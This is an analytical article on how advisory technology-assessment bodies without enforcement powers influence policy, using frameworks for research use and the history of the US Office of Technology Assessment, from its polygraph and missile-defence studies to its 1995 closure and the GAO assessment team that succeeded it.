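# Do advisory horizon-scanning bodies without enforcement powers change technology policy?

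## What advisory bodies do and how their influence can be judged

Many governments and parliaments maintain public bodies that study new technologies and advise on how to handle them. These bodies can publish findings and set out options, but they have no enforcement powers, meaning they cannot legally demand information, order or stop anyone's conduct, or impose penalties. The US Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972, was the first model. The newest kind are AI safety institutes, which governments have founded since 2023 to test advanced AI models and advise on their risks. Most of these institutes also lack regulatory powers. Judging whether such advice changes policy takes care, because laws seldom record where their ideas came from.

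### Assessment, scanning and foresight

Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely effects and of the policy options for handling it. The Europäische Akademie (2004), a German research institute, uses the example of a bridge to explain how this differs from engineering. An engineer works out how to build the bridge, while an assessor asks whether people need to cross the river there, compares the bridge with a ferry, and examines how each option would affect health, the economy and the environment. Parliamentary technology assessment is the same work done by or for a legislature.

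Horizon scanning starts earlier, with less information, and is a systematic search for early signs of developments that policy may have to deal with. Foresight is the structured study of several possible futures, often as written scenarios, to inform present decisions. The Europäische Akademie treats foresight mostly as groundwork for assessment, since surveying a technology's consequences requires some idea of how it might develop. In practice these activities overlap, and one office may do all of them.

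Early advice faces the Collingridge dilemma: advisers know little about a technology's effects while it is young, but by the time those effects are clear, policy can do much less to shape it. A scanning body accepts this uncertainty so that it can advise early, and its early warnings therefore tend to be vague. This makes its influence difficult to measure later, because a vague warning is hard to recognise in a law.

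### Who asks, and what happens without powers

The client is the committee, minister or parliament that asks for the advice and ought to use it. Clients can also come from outside politics. *Embracing Variety* (Ganzevles, van Est and Nentwich, 2014) places technology assessment between parliament, government, science and society, and finds possible clients in each. Some offices wait for requests, as the European Parliament's does, while others set their own programme. Demand can exceed what an office can take on. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, in which members of the European network of such offices describe themselves, reports that in one round the German parliament proposed close to 70 topics to its assessment office, which had room for 12. Clients rarely seek advice because they lack facts. Representative Rush Holt told a congressional hearing that Congress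 had plenty of information but lacked the ability to judge how valid, credible or useful it was (AIP, 2006).

An advisory body without enforcement powers depends on other people's goodwill when it gathers evidence and when it delivers its findings. A former staff member of the Office of Technology Assessment recalls in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that federal agencies were sometimes reluctant to hand over data on their research programmes. The office then turned to the members of Congress on its board, who could subpoena the data through their own committees if necessary. An AI safety institute usually has only voluntary access to a model, which the developer grants by agreement and can withdraw.

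The client may shelve the report once it is out. Some bodies have a little protection against this. A duty to respond, set by rule or firm custom, requires the government to answer the advice in public. A statutory footing, meaning that legislation sets out the body's existence, tasks or powers, makes the body harder to abolish quietly. Neither obliges anyone to follow the advice, and most assessors would not want that. The Europäische Akademie observes that policy makers would regard any attempt by assessors to prescribe their decisions as illegitimate.

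### How policy makers use advice

Carol Weiss, a Harvard scholar who studied how officials use research, drew the distinctions that most later work relies on. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) sets them out. Instrumental use applies a finding directly to a decision. Conceptual use changes how policy makers think about a problem. Tactical use means citing research to support or attack a position. Other scholars add a symbolic variant, in which an organisation collects evidence it has no real intention of weighing. A further type, imposed use, in which a rule requires officials to act on evidence, is rare. In 2011, US federal programmes that had to demonstrate their effectiveness to receive money accounted for about $1.2 billion of a $670 billion budget.

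Instrumental use corresponds to direct influence, where a specific decision, law or budget line follows the advice. People usually have this in mind when they ask whether an advisory body "works", and Weiss thought it uncommon. AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, a summary of her 1979 paper of that name, lists the conditions it requires. There must be a well-defined decision, people with the authority to take it, and a question whose answer depends at least partly on information. The findings must be clear, arrive while those people are working on the matter, and not conflict with a strong political interest. Weiss called it "wildly optimistic" to expect this routinely.

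Weiss later added a more basic difficulty, which is that many decisions are not made at any one moment. In *Evaluation for Decisions*, a 1987 address, she described how small steps in many different offices close off some options until a line of action exists, which people recognise as a decision only in retrospect. People in such a process act on what they already believe rather than looking for a report.

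Advice can still matter there if it has already changed those beliefs. Such influence is indirect. It changes what decision makers know, debate or treat as a problem, even if no decision can be traced to it. Weiss called this process "enlightenment", but she did not think it was always good, because half-true and oversimplified ideas spread the same way as sound ones. She suggested calling the spread of unsound ideas "endarkenment".

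The remaining possibility is that the client has already decided and wants advice that will justify the decision. *Congressional committees as users of analysis* (1989) reports interviews with committee staff, who used analysis primarily for political advantage but also took it seriously as a warning of problems and as guidance on particular issues. Advice can still have some influence when it is used politically. The National Research Council points out that a politician who argues from evidence makes it harder for opponents to ignore that evidence. A report that changes nobody's mind may also help one side win a close vote. But an adviser cannot truthfully claim to have prompted a decision that the minister had made months before.

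### A map of possible effects

European practitioners tried to classify these possibilities in the TAMI project (Technology Assessment in Europe; between Method and Impact), and the Europäische Akademie published the results. They defined impact as any change in what the relevant people know, think or do about a technological issue. They then made a nine-cell table, with these three kinds of change on one axis and the technical, social and policy aspects of the issue on the other.

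| | Technical and scientific aspects | Social aspects | Policy aspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising knowledge | Scientific assessment: options and consequences become visible | Social mapping: the structure of a conflict becomes clear | Policy analysis: goals and existing policies come under study |
| Forming attitudes | Agenda setting: a new topic enters debate | Mediation: opponents reconsider or begin to talk | Restructuring the policy debate: new options get a hearing |
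| Starting action | Reframing the debate: new research or a new policy direction | New ways of deciding: a wider circle takes part | Decision taken: a law, a programme, a choice between options |

A study of silicone breast implants illustrates the top row. Self-help groups of women patients had petitioned the European Parliament for a ban. The Parliament's assessment service hired experts from Madrid, who searched the scientific literature and questioned patients, surgeons and manufacturers. In June 2000 they set out three options: change nothing, ban the implants, or keep them with better information, quality control and surveillance. The Europäische Akademie classifies the case as social mapping because the study showed what each side wanted and why neither extreme was tenable. But the European Commission put the implants in a stricter class of medical device in 2003, so the case could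 almost as well go in the bottom row.

In 2002 the Dutch parliament asked the government for a single ethical framework for judging biotechnology. The Rathenau Institute, the country's assessment office, interviewed five members of parliament and twelve people from expert committees, companies and campaign groups, then held a round table. Most participants preferred a regular analysis of trends. The institute reported this to parliament in a letter in October 2003, just before the debate, and the responsible state secretary proposed a trend analysis every two years. But the proposal left the work to the existing expert committees, while the institute had wanted outside organisations and the public to take part.

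The bottom row covers the Sänger, a reusable German spaceplane. In 1991 the research committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, asked its assessment office how to continue the hypersonic flight programme that was funding the plane's development. The office offered several options, and the committee unanimously chose one that cut back work on the Sänger and opened the programme to rival designs. The full Bundestag agreed in March 1993, and the government confirmed in December 1996 that it had reduced the work.

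The typology helps to state exactly what someone claims, but it is little help in testing whether the claim is true. Its definition of impact is so wide that it would count a single member of parliament learning something. The practitioners were especially modest about the bottom row. They held that assessors have no methods of their own for bringing about decisions, and that decisions depend on the state of politics.

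### Why credit is hard to assign

Policy decisions have many causes, and a report is seldom a major one. According to Katz (1993), members of the US Congress vote based on their sense of what constituents want and on input from colleagues, staff, interest groups, and party and executive officials. Katz also cites the political scientist John Kingdon's finding that reading is never the determining factor. Documents also provide little evidence of a report's influence. The German parliamentary office states in EPTA's table that proposed legislation never quotes the sources that may have inspired it.

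Delay also makes an advisory body's influence harder to trace. In 1989 a panel of Danish citizens warned that employers and insurers might use genetic tests to discriminate. Denmark passed a law in the mid-1990s, after the bill had been widened to cover health tests in general. The link to the panel can still be traced because the parliamentary negotiations referred to it. The Europäische Akademie calls the case a rare example of documented long-term impact.

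Advisory offices write most of the accounts of their own success, including the TAMI examples above, and they have budgets to defend. The figures they offer tend to measure popularity. In the EPTA table, the British parliamentary office cites a survey of 50 parliamentarians, over 80% of whom had used its briefings more than once in the past year. This is good evidence that they found the briefings useful, but almost no evidence about whether the briefings changed their decisions. Asking users also has limits, because they probably cannot distinguish sharply between the ways they use knowledge, as the National Research Council notes.

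Influence is even harder to establish when the advice is to do nothing. A German study concluded in 2002 that electronic commerce needed no urgent political action. The Bundestag debated it in committee and decided in September 2003 not to return to the topic. The account in the Europäische Akademie's volume describes this as parliament following the main recommendation. That may be right, but parliament might also have dropped the topic because it had lost interest.

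The cases people remember are not a fair sample. The Office of Technology Assessment produced nearly 800 reports, and The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized* judges that a report only "occasionally" had a clear, identifiable impact. Well-known successes can show how reports influence policy, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

### Four checks

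Influence can still be judged despite these difficulties, but a claim of influence needs more than one kind of support. Four checks cover most of the ways such a claim can be wrong.

The easiest check is whether the advice came before the decision. This rules out many claims of influence, provided one dates the decision correctly. A minister may have settled the matter in private long before the vote, so drafts, speeches and budget papers are better evidence of when the decision was made than the date on the law.

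One test of influence is whether the content of the advice can be traced in the decision. Specific content is much stronger evidence than general content. If an office recommends "stronger oversight" and a law strengthens oversight, the match is very weak evidence that the office influenced the law. An unusual threshold or exemption that appears in both texts is real evidence. The lack of a trace weakens a claim of direct influence but leaves indirect influence possible.

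One form of evidence that advice influenced a decision is testimony from the people who made it. This evidence is strongest when they gain nothing by crediting the advice, for instance when a minister concedes that a report changed the government's plans. Praise from a politician who already wanted the result is weaker evidence, since the politician can use an impartial report to deflect criticism.

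The hardest and most important check is whether rival causes would have produced the decision anyway. In *Climbing the Ladder*, Landry includes this check in the definition of instrumental use, which covers only decisions "that would not have been made otherwise". Nobody can observe the alternative, so the answer is always a judgement. It can draw on what the government planned beforehand, what else happened at the time, and what similar countries did without the advice.

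A claim of direct influence needs support from all four. Indirect influence involves no single decision to examine, so the same questions apply to the change in debate, namely whether a problem or idea entered discussion after the report, in recognisable form, and without a more obvious source than the report.

In a hypothetical case, a parliamentary office publishes a report on delivery drones in March. It recommends a public register of operators, a minimum flying height of 60 metres over homes, and an exemption from that minimum for drones carrying medicines to rural clinics. The following January, the transport ministry issues rules that contain all three, and the office announces that the government has adopted its report.

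The register fails the timing test because the minister had promised it in a speech the previous autumn. At most, the office gave the minister a respectable argument for that promise. The other two provisions came after the report and match it exactly, but officials' testimony about their origins differs. A ministry official says that the 60-metre height limit came from a neighbouring country's rules. Those rules would probably have led to the limit without any advice. The official who drafted the exemption for medicines says that nobody in the ministry had thought of clinics until they read the report. The neighbouring country's rules contain no such exemption, and no company or patient group had asked for one. The office can therefore fairly claim direct influence on the exemption, but it has no good claim to the height limit.

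## The US Office of Technology Assessment: how it worked and which decisions it affected

Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment because its members did not want to depend on the president's experts. By 1972 they had argued over a supersonic airliner, an antiballistic missile system and an oil pipeline across Alaska, and each time the executive branch had far more technical staff than they did. Senator Edward Bartlett had complained in 1963 that committees often took expert advice from the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its money. In a 1995 article included in the office's digital archive, *The OTA Legacy*, Gregory Kunkle argues that rivalry with the executive branch mattered more to the founding than worry about technology's side effects.

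The rivalry also shaped the governing board. Under the bill that reached the House floor in February 1972, the president would have appointed four of its members. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, calculated that the president would in effect control seven of the eleven votes, and he persuaded the House to fill the board with members of Congress instead. The House passed the bill 256 to 118, with Republicans almost evenly split. Negotiators from the two chambers then settled on a board of six senators and six representatives, with three from each party in each group.

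The Technology Assessment Act became law on 13 October 1972. It made the office's basic function to give Congress "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. Graves and Kosar (2018) point out in *Bring in the Nerds* that the office's statutory duties did not include advising Congress on how to legislate. The omission was deliberate. When a conservative member objected during the debate to the description of the board as a "policymaking body", the bill's manager immediately dropped the phrase.

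The office had stronger powers to gather information than most advisory bodies. Federal agencies had a legal duty to supply the information it asked for, and its board could issue subpoenas by majority vote. But neither the board nor the staff could order an agency or a company to change what it was doing, and the Act barred the office from running its own laboratories or test facilities.

Emilio Daddario, the Connecticut Democrat who first proposed the office and became its first director, wanted it to watch for harmful developments and warn about them. But when outside members of its advisory council began suggesting topics at a joint meeting in January 1974, the board's vice-chairman told them that Congress "would immediately rebel" at any sign of policymaking. The office surveyed committee staff about their priorities instead. According to Kunkle, it soon spent most of its time answering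 requests. Although Congress had founded it partly for horizon scanning, the office became an assessment service for committees, which mostly asked about matters already before them.

### From request to report

The chair of any congressional committee could request a study, acting alone or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. The board could also request one, and so could the director after consulting the board. Most requests came from a chair and the senior minority member together. Staff first checked whether they had the resources, whether they could usefully answer the question, and whether interest in it was broad and bipartisan. The director then took a proposal to the board, which decided whether to go ahead and approved the budget.

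Each major study had a small project team, outside contractors and an advisory panel of experts and interested parties. The panel usually met two or three times to help define the question and criticise drafts, but nobody asked its members to agree with one another. Peter Blair, an assistant director, said in a 1994 speech that if a consensus had been possible, Congress probably would not have asked for the study. Up to a hundred outside reviewers might also read a draft.

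The board voted again before releasing a study, to certify that the staff had followed the process and considered all the relevant interests. The vote did not commit members to the study's contents. Blair recalled that one member voted to release a study of the textile industry and the next day issued a press release attacking some of its policy options, which Blair thought was perfectly proper.

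A typical assessment took 18 to 24 months and had direct costs of about $500,000, plus indirect costs that were often substantial. It seldom contained specific recommendations, but described several options and the probable consequences of each. The office started around 20 projects a year. Its annual funding grew from $2 million at the start to $21.3 million in 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

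A 1983 study of lie detectors went through these stages unusually fast, in nine months. On 3 February the House Committee on Government Operations asked the office to review the evidence on whether polygraphs work. Jack Brooks, the committee's chairman, who had redesigned the board eleven years earlier, made the request with the support of Frank Horton, the committee's senior Republican. They asked the office to judge only scientific validity and leave aside privacy, ethics, constitutionality and practical usefulness. Its staff went through earlier reviews, examined field and laboratory studies, and surveyed federal agencies. The director, John Gibbons, presented the findings at a hearing on 19 October. The office published them in November as a technical memorandum, *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983), rather than a full assessment.

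### Neutrality as a way to survive

The office offered options without recommendations. Legislators rarely want instructions, which is reason enough for this practice, but the political scientist Bruce Bimber gives a less obvious explanation in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*. He connects the way experts behave with the structure of the institution they serve, and on his account the office stayed neutral to survive, whatever its staff's professional ideals. An adviser to a president serves one person and can gain by being loyal, whereas the office did studies for committees with competing interests, and both parties had a say over its budget. After the 1980 election Republicans controlled the Senate and Democrats the House, so a report that pleased the chair of one committee could easily anger the chair of another. By taking no side, the office avoided making enemies who could threaten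 its survival.

The office's history mostly fits this argument. In its early years critics saw it as the property of Senator Edward Kennedy, a Democrat on its board, and in 1977 opponents accused him of trying to make a long-time aide its director. Gibbons, who led the office from 1979, kept it out of controversy as far as possible. When a new Republican senator tried to remove its funding in the early 1980s, fellow Republicans stopped the attempt. By 1991 members of both parties considered the office highly credible, according to a joint project of the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution, two Washington think tanks. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) quotes the project's explanation that the office had avoided "taking firm stands on policy issues". The quality of its work probably also helped, and the two effects are hard to separate.

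Neutrality also makes the office's influence harder to establish. If a report sets out four sensible options and Congress adopts one, that is weak evidence of influence, since Congress would probably have chosen something on the list anyway. Making a recommendation is politically riskier, but anyone can see later whether the government followed it. For an office that offers only options, it is more useful to look for cases where a report introduced an option nobody had considered before, or where a technical finding removed one from the debate.

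### Polygraphs

The lie-detector study could influence whether the government expanded its use of polygraph tests. In March 1983 President Reagan directed agencies to change their rules so they could require employees to take polygraph tests in leak investigations. In June the Defense Department proposed using polygraphs to screen people with access to its most sensitive information, including at random intervals. Under both plans, employees who refused a test could face adverse consequences.

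The office concluded that no single figure could describe how accurate polygraphs are, because accuracy depends on what they are used for. For criminal investigations, it found 28 studies of acceptable quality, in which examiners correctly identified between 17% and 100% of the guilty. Overall, the tests did better than chance but made significant errors. For personnel screening, it found only four studies, all seriously flawed, and none addressed validity.

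It also explained why screening would go wrong even with a very good test. If 50 people in a group of 1,000 are guilty and the test is right 95% of the time, it will catch about 47 of the guilty but also fail about 47 of the 950 innocent people. Half of those who fail will be innocent. The result gets worse as guilt gets rarer. By the same arithmetic, if there were only one leaker among the 1,000, about 50 innocent people would fail.

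These findings arrived too late to influence Congress's decision to delay the Defense Department's plan. On 26 July Brooks had already secured an amendment that stopped the department from putting the plan into effect before 15 April 1984. The prospect of expert findings may still have made the delay easier to defend.

The House Committee on Government Operations published its own report, *The Administration's Initiatives to Expand Polygraph Use and Impose Lifelong Censorship* (1983), afterwards, on 22 November. The report reproduces the screening calculation and cites the study as one of the grounds for concluding that the proposed uses had no scientific support and should not go ahead. This satisfies the checks on timing, content and testimony. The fourth check, on rival causes, is harder to satisfy because the committee was already sceptical. It had decided in 1965 that no scientific evidence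 supported the polygraph, and in 1976 it had recommended that federal agencies stop using it altogether. The study gave the committee a better argument, and perhaps a more precise one, since it now objected to particular uses of the polygraph. Six Republican members still dissented from the report.

The study plausibly had some indirect influence on the debate over the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which restricted lie-detector tests by private employers. It came before the Act, and its finding about the lack of research on pre-employment screening applied to private employers as much as to the Pentagon. Accuracy was also a subject of the hearing that the House Committee on Education and Labor (1987) held on the bill. But Brooks and Horton had asked about the federal government's use of polygraphs, and the Congressional Research Service (1985) described intrusion into employees'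 personal lives as a major criticism of workplace polygraphs. People who objected on those grounds could have supported the Act even if polygraphs were perfectly accurate. Crediting the study with the Act itself would require much stronger evidence, such as a sponsor who changed position after reading the study.

### Missile defence

In 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shield the country from ballistic missiles. In April 1984 the office published a background paper by the physicist Ashton Carter on one part of the plan, directed-energy weapons such as lasers in space. Carter was sceptical, and his paper received far more press coverage than the office's work usually did. More studies of missile defence followed.

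The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused the Office of Technology Assessment of political bias and of disclosing sensitive information. Experts from the missile defence programme and from Los Alamos National Laboratory questioned the paper's technical accuracy. Gibbons asked three analysts to review the paper, and they commended it and advised against withdrawing it. Heritage replied that the three were already unsympathetic to missile defence. In the same publication, however, it said the office's quality controls were as careful as those of its sister agencies. Its complaint was partly about procedure, because it objected most to work that the board had neither requested nor reviewed.

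The office's criticism of the programme seems to have been right. Graves and Kosar, writing for a free-market think tank, note that the programme turned out not to be viable with 1980s technology. Representative Rush Holt, a physicist, said in 2016 that the office could see the technology "wouldn't work as claimed, so they said so".

The critique was right, but that does not show that it changed a decision. In The Scientist, Vary Coates, a former member of the office's staff, gives the "controversy" over "Star Wars", the popular name for the programme, as an example of a clear and identifiable impact, but this is not evidence that the office changed a vote or a budget. An effect on the debate is much easier to support, because the critique came early, reached the newspapers and made the programme's opponents look technically respectable.

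Some of the best evidence that the office's work on missile defence had an effect comes from its critics. Senator Jesse Helms complained in 1988 that most of the office's reports were "useless or irrelevant" but that its work on missile defence was "pernicious". His choice of word implies that he thought the work had an effect, although he had an obvious reason to exaggerate the harm. The case for direct influence on the missile defence programme remains weak, because the main alternative explanation for its later difficulties is that the technology did not work, which would probably have caused trouble even without a critical report.

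### Computers for Social Security

Graves and Kosar argue that the office could save public money by advising against wasteful spending, and that it was fairly successful at this. Supporters can point to its work on the Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits. In 1982 the agency announced a plan to rebuild its computer systems and told Congress that its services might otherwise suffer serious disruption. The office reviewed the effort in *The Social Security Administration and Information Technology* (1986) and reviewed the agency's computing plans again in 1994. The agency later listed both reviews as "major studies" of its technology.

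To credit the office with a saving, one would need to know what the agency intended to buy, what it bought instead, and why it changed its mind. The reason is hard to establish because the office was not the only critic. In September 1986, a month before the office's report came out, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, told the agency to reconsider a $64 million purchase of furniture for computer workstations. *ADP Workstations* (1986) gives GAO's reasons, including that the agency planned to buy substantially more furniture than it needed. If the agency then spent less, GAO has at least as good a claim to the saving, because it had advised against a specific purchase. The office seldom did that, since it dealt in options.

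The office may still have had an indirect influence. A broad study of whether a modernisation plan made sense may have encouraged Congress to ask harder questions about every purchase under it. Nobody can put a dollar figure on that influence without guessing how much the agency would otherwise have wasted.

### Oregon's health plan

In the early 1990s Oregon proposed to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to more of its residents. To pay for this, it would rank medical treatments and cover only those above a cut-off. The office's analysis became part of the national argument over the plan. In *In Memoriam*, a speech given just before the office closed, Houghton (1995), a Republican member of its board, proudly recalls that both defenders and opponents of the plan cited the office's work.

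If both sides of a debate found support in an OTA analysis, that is excellent evidence that the analysis was neutral. It is much weaker evidence that the analysis influenced the outcome, because its existence cannot explain why either side won. Each side may have been using it tactically, in Weiss's sense. The analysis could still have improved the debate by forcing both sides to use the same facts, but that would not show that it changed the outcome.

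Houghton makes a larger claim for the office's earlier health work, saying it set the stage for the "booming industry" of health technology assessment. Between 1975 and 1980, the office's staff showed how little evidence supported many decisions about medical technology, compared methods for evaluating treatments, and worked out how to include economic trade-offs. This is a plausible example of what Weiss called enlightenment, since the ideas appeared early and the later field addresses the same questions. But rising medical costs would have given governments and insurers a strong reason to ask those questions anyway. Houghton was also not a neutral witness, having tried to save most of the office's staff and funds.

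### Late reports and uncounted effects

The most common complaint about the office, from supporters as well as critics, was that it was slow. Robert Walker, a Republican who had chaired the House science committee, wrote in 2001 that its reports too often came "well after the decisions had been made". The congressional timetable supports his criticism, because each Congress lasts two years and bills that have not passed by then expire. A study of 18 to 24 months could take up almost all of that time, and the chair who had requested it might no longer hold the post when it arrived.

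Other critics doubted that anyone read the reports even when they were on time. Senator Jim Sasser, who oversaw the office's budget in 1979, passed on complaints that most of its studies ended up "in the warehouse gathering dust", stressing that these were his colleagues' accusations and not his own. The complaints matter because they came from some of the office's clients, and its only power was to inform them.

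The office's staff partly overcame the problem of delay by sharing findings before publication. They briefed members, wrote memoranda and testified, at the busiest times more than once a week. The committee received the lie-detector findings at a hearing before the printed memorandum appeared. Some reports also stayed useful for a long time. In 1990, after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, the office reissued a 1975 study of tanker safety. The reissue reflects well on the analysis, but it also suggests that the early warning had too little effect.

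Nobody seems to have counted how many of the office's roughly 750 publications can be tied to a decision. These include background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. According to Houghton's tribute, the office served 30 to 60 committees and subcommittees a year, the government printer sold 48,000 copies of its reports in 1980 alone, and one study of climate change helped Congress evaluate more than 131 pieces of legislation. These figures show strong demand for the office's work, but not how often it changed a member's vote.

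Coates judged that the office's analysis had clear effects only occasionally. More often, it influenced the media and prominent constituents, and Congress reacted to them. This may well be accurate, but such indirect influence would be almost impossible to trace to the office, because members would sincerely say that they had listened to their voters.

*How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, measures something close to indirect influence. It draws on data on 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018. The paper compares how invitations changed after the office closed in 1995 at committees that had relied heavily on Congress's internal experts and at committees that had relied on them less. The number of technical and scientific witnesses invited by the heavily reliant committees fell sharply, so these committees did not replace the advice they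 had lost by calling more outside scientists.

A likely explanation is that committees need some expertise of their own to know which experts to invite and what to ask them. If so, the office affected what Congress heard even when nobody cited its reports. The comparison is imperfect because the new Republican majority also cut other congressional staff at the same time, and those cuts may have hit the same committees hardest. It also measures only who testified, and hearing from more scientists does not necessarily lead a committee to change its bill.

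## Why Congress closed the office in 1995 and what replaced it

In November 1994 Republicans won control of both chambers of Congress for the first time in four decades. House Republicans had campaigned on the Contract with America, a list of promises that included cutting Congress's own spending. A handful of conservatives had tried to end the Office of Technology Assessment's funding in 1993, according to The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*, but they failed while Democrats controlled both chambers. After the election the Senate Republican Policy Committee took up the idea. Kunkle (1995) reports in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* that the committee argued the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of the office's duties.

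### The votes

The annual bill that funds Congress reached the House floor in June 1995 with no money for the office. Amo Houghton, the New York Republican on its board, proposed a compromise that would move the office into the Congressional Research Service, part of the Library of Congress, and cut its budget from $22 million to $15 million. Henry Hyde, another Republican who supported the plan, said it would cut 50 of 190 jobs.

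AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995) gives the counts for three House votes. The first, 228 to 201, replaced a more generous Democratic amendment with Houghton's version. The second, on whether to add that version to the bill, failed 213 to 214. Democrats accused the Republican leadership of ignoring two Democrats who were still trying to vote, and after an uproar the leaders agreed to cancel the result. On 22 June the House voted again and passed the amendment 220 to 204. The Congressional Research Service's history of the office wrongly says the amendment failed; the roll call is in the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995). Just before the 22 June vote, Ron Packard, the California Republican in charge of the bill, warned members that the Speaker, Newt Gingrich, "very strongly" opposed the plan, and objected that it would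 take $16.5 million from the Library of Congress.

The Senate was less friendly. On 20 July six senators from both parties proposed keeping the office open on $15 million, with a plan to merge it with two other congressional agencies by 2002. They included Orrin Hatch, a conservative who had quarrelled bitterly with the office's director in the late 1970s. Their amendment lost 54 to 45 (AIP, *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee*, 1995), so five senators changing sides would have reversed the result.

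A committee drawn from both chambers then had to settle the difference. Earlier votes suggested that all but one of its likely Republican members opposed the office. The committee chose to close it, and each chamber could only accept or reject the whole bill, not amend the committee's text. That text provided $6,115,000 for an "orderly shutdown", according to the Congressional Record, but the Congressional Research Service found that the office received only $3.6 million for this.

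The office closed on 29 September 1995. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress' Own 'Think Tank' Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* reports a saving of $22 million a year and the loss of all 200 jobs. In its last year the staff hurried to finish 60 to 65 reports instead of the usual 50 or so, according to Leary (1995), in *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*. They had to abandon several others, including one on weapons of mass destruction in the hands of terrorists.

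Being established by statute did not protect the office, because Congress could close it by ending its funding. Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so the office still exists in law, but it has no board, staff or money.

### Why this office

Abolishing the office was worth more as a symbol than as a way to save money. The office cost about 1% of Congress's budget, and the House bill was $26 million below its spending limit, so members could have kept the office at full size and still met the limit. The New Atlantis argues that getting rid of a whole agency, however small, made the new majority's promise to cut spending more credible. Republicans also hoped to abolish much bigger bodies, including the Commerce Department, and the office was the first they closed.

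The leaders' main public argument was that the office duplicated other agencies' work. Packard told the House that the Congressional Research Service and GAO could "do the same thing". Opponents had made the same objection before the office existed. But Charles Bowsher, the head of GAO, said that its staff had fallen from at least 5,300 to 3,500 and that it lacked the expertise for most of the office's high-technology reports. The Senate committee that wanted to close the office also rejected the House's plan to move it into the Congressional Research Service, saying that the two bodies' purposes and methods were "quite different". That is hard to reconcile with the claim of duplication, which was probably more a justification for the closure than a cause of it.

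The complaint that reports came too late was better founded, but members had been making it for years, so it can't explain why Congress acted in 1995. Opponents also suggested replacing the office with the National Academy of Sciences, whose studies regularly took longer.

Some Republicans thought the office was biased. In *Fat City*, a 1980 book about government waste, the journalist Donald Lambro claimed that its studies dwelt on Senator Kennedy's favourite subjects and always supported his views. The office's later studies of missile defence did more damage. The last of them, in 1988, concluded that the system could destroy at best "a modest fraction" of incoming Soviet missiles, and Democrats used it to argue for scaling the programme back. Granger Morgan, who once worked at the office, says in *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) that the missile defence work was part of the trouble.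 According to The New Atlantis, many leading Republicans believed the office was too liberal to keep funding but rarely said so in public. Perceived bias is therefore a plausible motive for the closure, but it is hard to document.

But Republicans can't all have resented the office over missile defence. Curt Weldon, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on military research, called the closure shortsighted and voted for Houghton's attempt to save the office. The resentment probably mattered most among the party's leaders, who controlled the bill.

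The remaining explanation is that few members would miss the office. Its studies went mainly to committee chairs and senior minority members, so ordinary members rarely dealt with it directly. The office's neutrality, which in Bimber's account had protected it from enemies, also left it with few strong supporters. John Gibbons, its former director, told Leary, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." The Federation of American Scientists, an advocacy group that keeps the office's archive, also blames a lack of demand in *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026). Committees did keep the office busy to the end, but the requests came from a small number of people, many of whom lost their power on the same day. The election replaced every committee chair and brought in many new members who barely knew the office existed.

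The best-supported explanation is that the new majority wanted a visible, symbolic cut and the office had little support, so abolishing it would hurt few members. The leaders' dislike of the office may then have decided a close contest. The closure was not inevitable, since the Republican-controlled House had voted to keep the office.

### What took its place

Congress at first ordered more studies from the National Academies, the chartered but non-governmental bodies that include the National Academy of Sciences, but the increase did not last. The Academies were an awkward substitute because their panels usually have to agree on a recommendation, whereas the office had offered options. They also did about five times as many studies for executive agencies as for Congress, which had originally wanted advice independent of the executive.

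In 2001 legislators told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a trial technology assessment. GAO chose to assess the use of biometrics, such as fingerprint and face recognition, at the border. It followed its normal audit procedures, held two meetings with a total of 35 outside experts, and published the result in November 2002. By April 2020 it had produced 16 assessments, slightly less than one a year and far fewer than the old office had produced. Congress was partly responsible for the slow pace. In 2004, for example, a Senate committee restricted new assessments to subjects that leaders in both chambers supported.

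GAO created a dedicated Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team in 2019, again at Congress's direction. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that the team has grown from 49 staff to more than 100. GAO told Duffany in September 2025 that it had published nearly 40 assessments since 2019, along with short explainers on new technologies. It issued its first regular horizon-scanning report in November 2024.

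GAO's team is a substantial replacement for the old office, but it differs from it. Kevin Kosar, who co-wrote *Bring in the Nerds*, calls the team "better than nothing". As an auditor, GAO mainly examines what a programme has already done. An analysis by the American Action Forum, a policy institute, found that GAO's reports contained fewer policy options than the old office's. The team is also vulnerable to disputes unrelated to technology. In 2025 a House bill proposed cutting GAO's overall budget by 49%, and GAO's head warned that he would have to curtail its science and technology work.

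Congress had meanwhile asked for a review of what it needed. The National Academy of Public Administration, which advises on how government is run, published the review in October 2019. It recommended strengthening both GAO and the Congressional Research Service and adding a small office, under a congressional science and technology adviser, to do horizon scanning and help committees recruit experts. The reviewers did not evaluate bringing back the Office of Technology Assessment, because they thought Congress had already chosen GAO for the work. One of them, Michael McCord, testified that Congress had for 25 years declined to revive the office, and he doubted that support for a new one would last.

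The review also found that committee staff had shrunk by 38% between 1981 and 2015, which left fewer people to read advice and act on it. A new office could only partly fix this problem.

### Whether Congress decided worse

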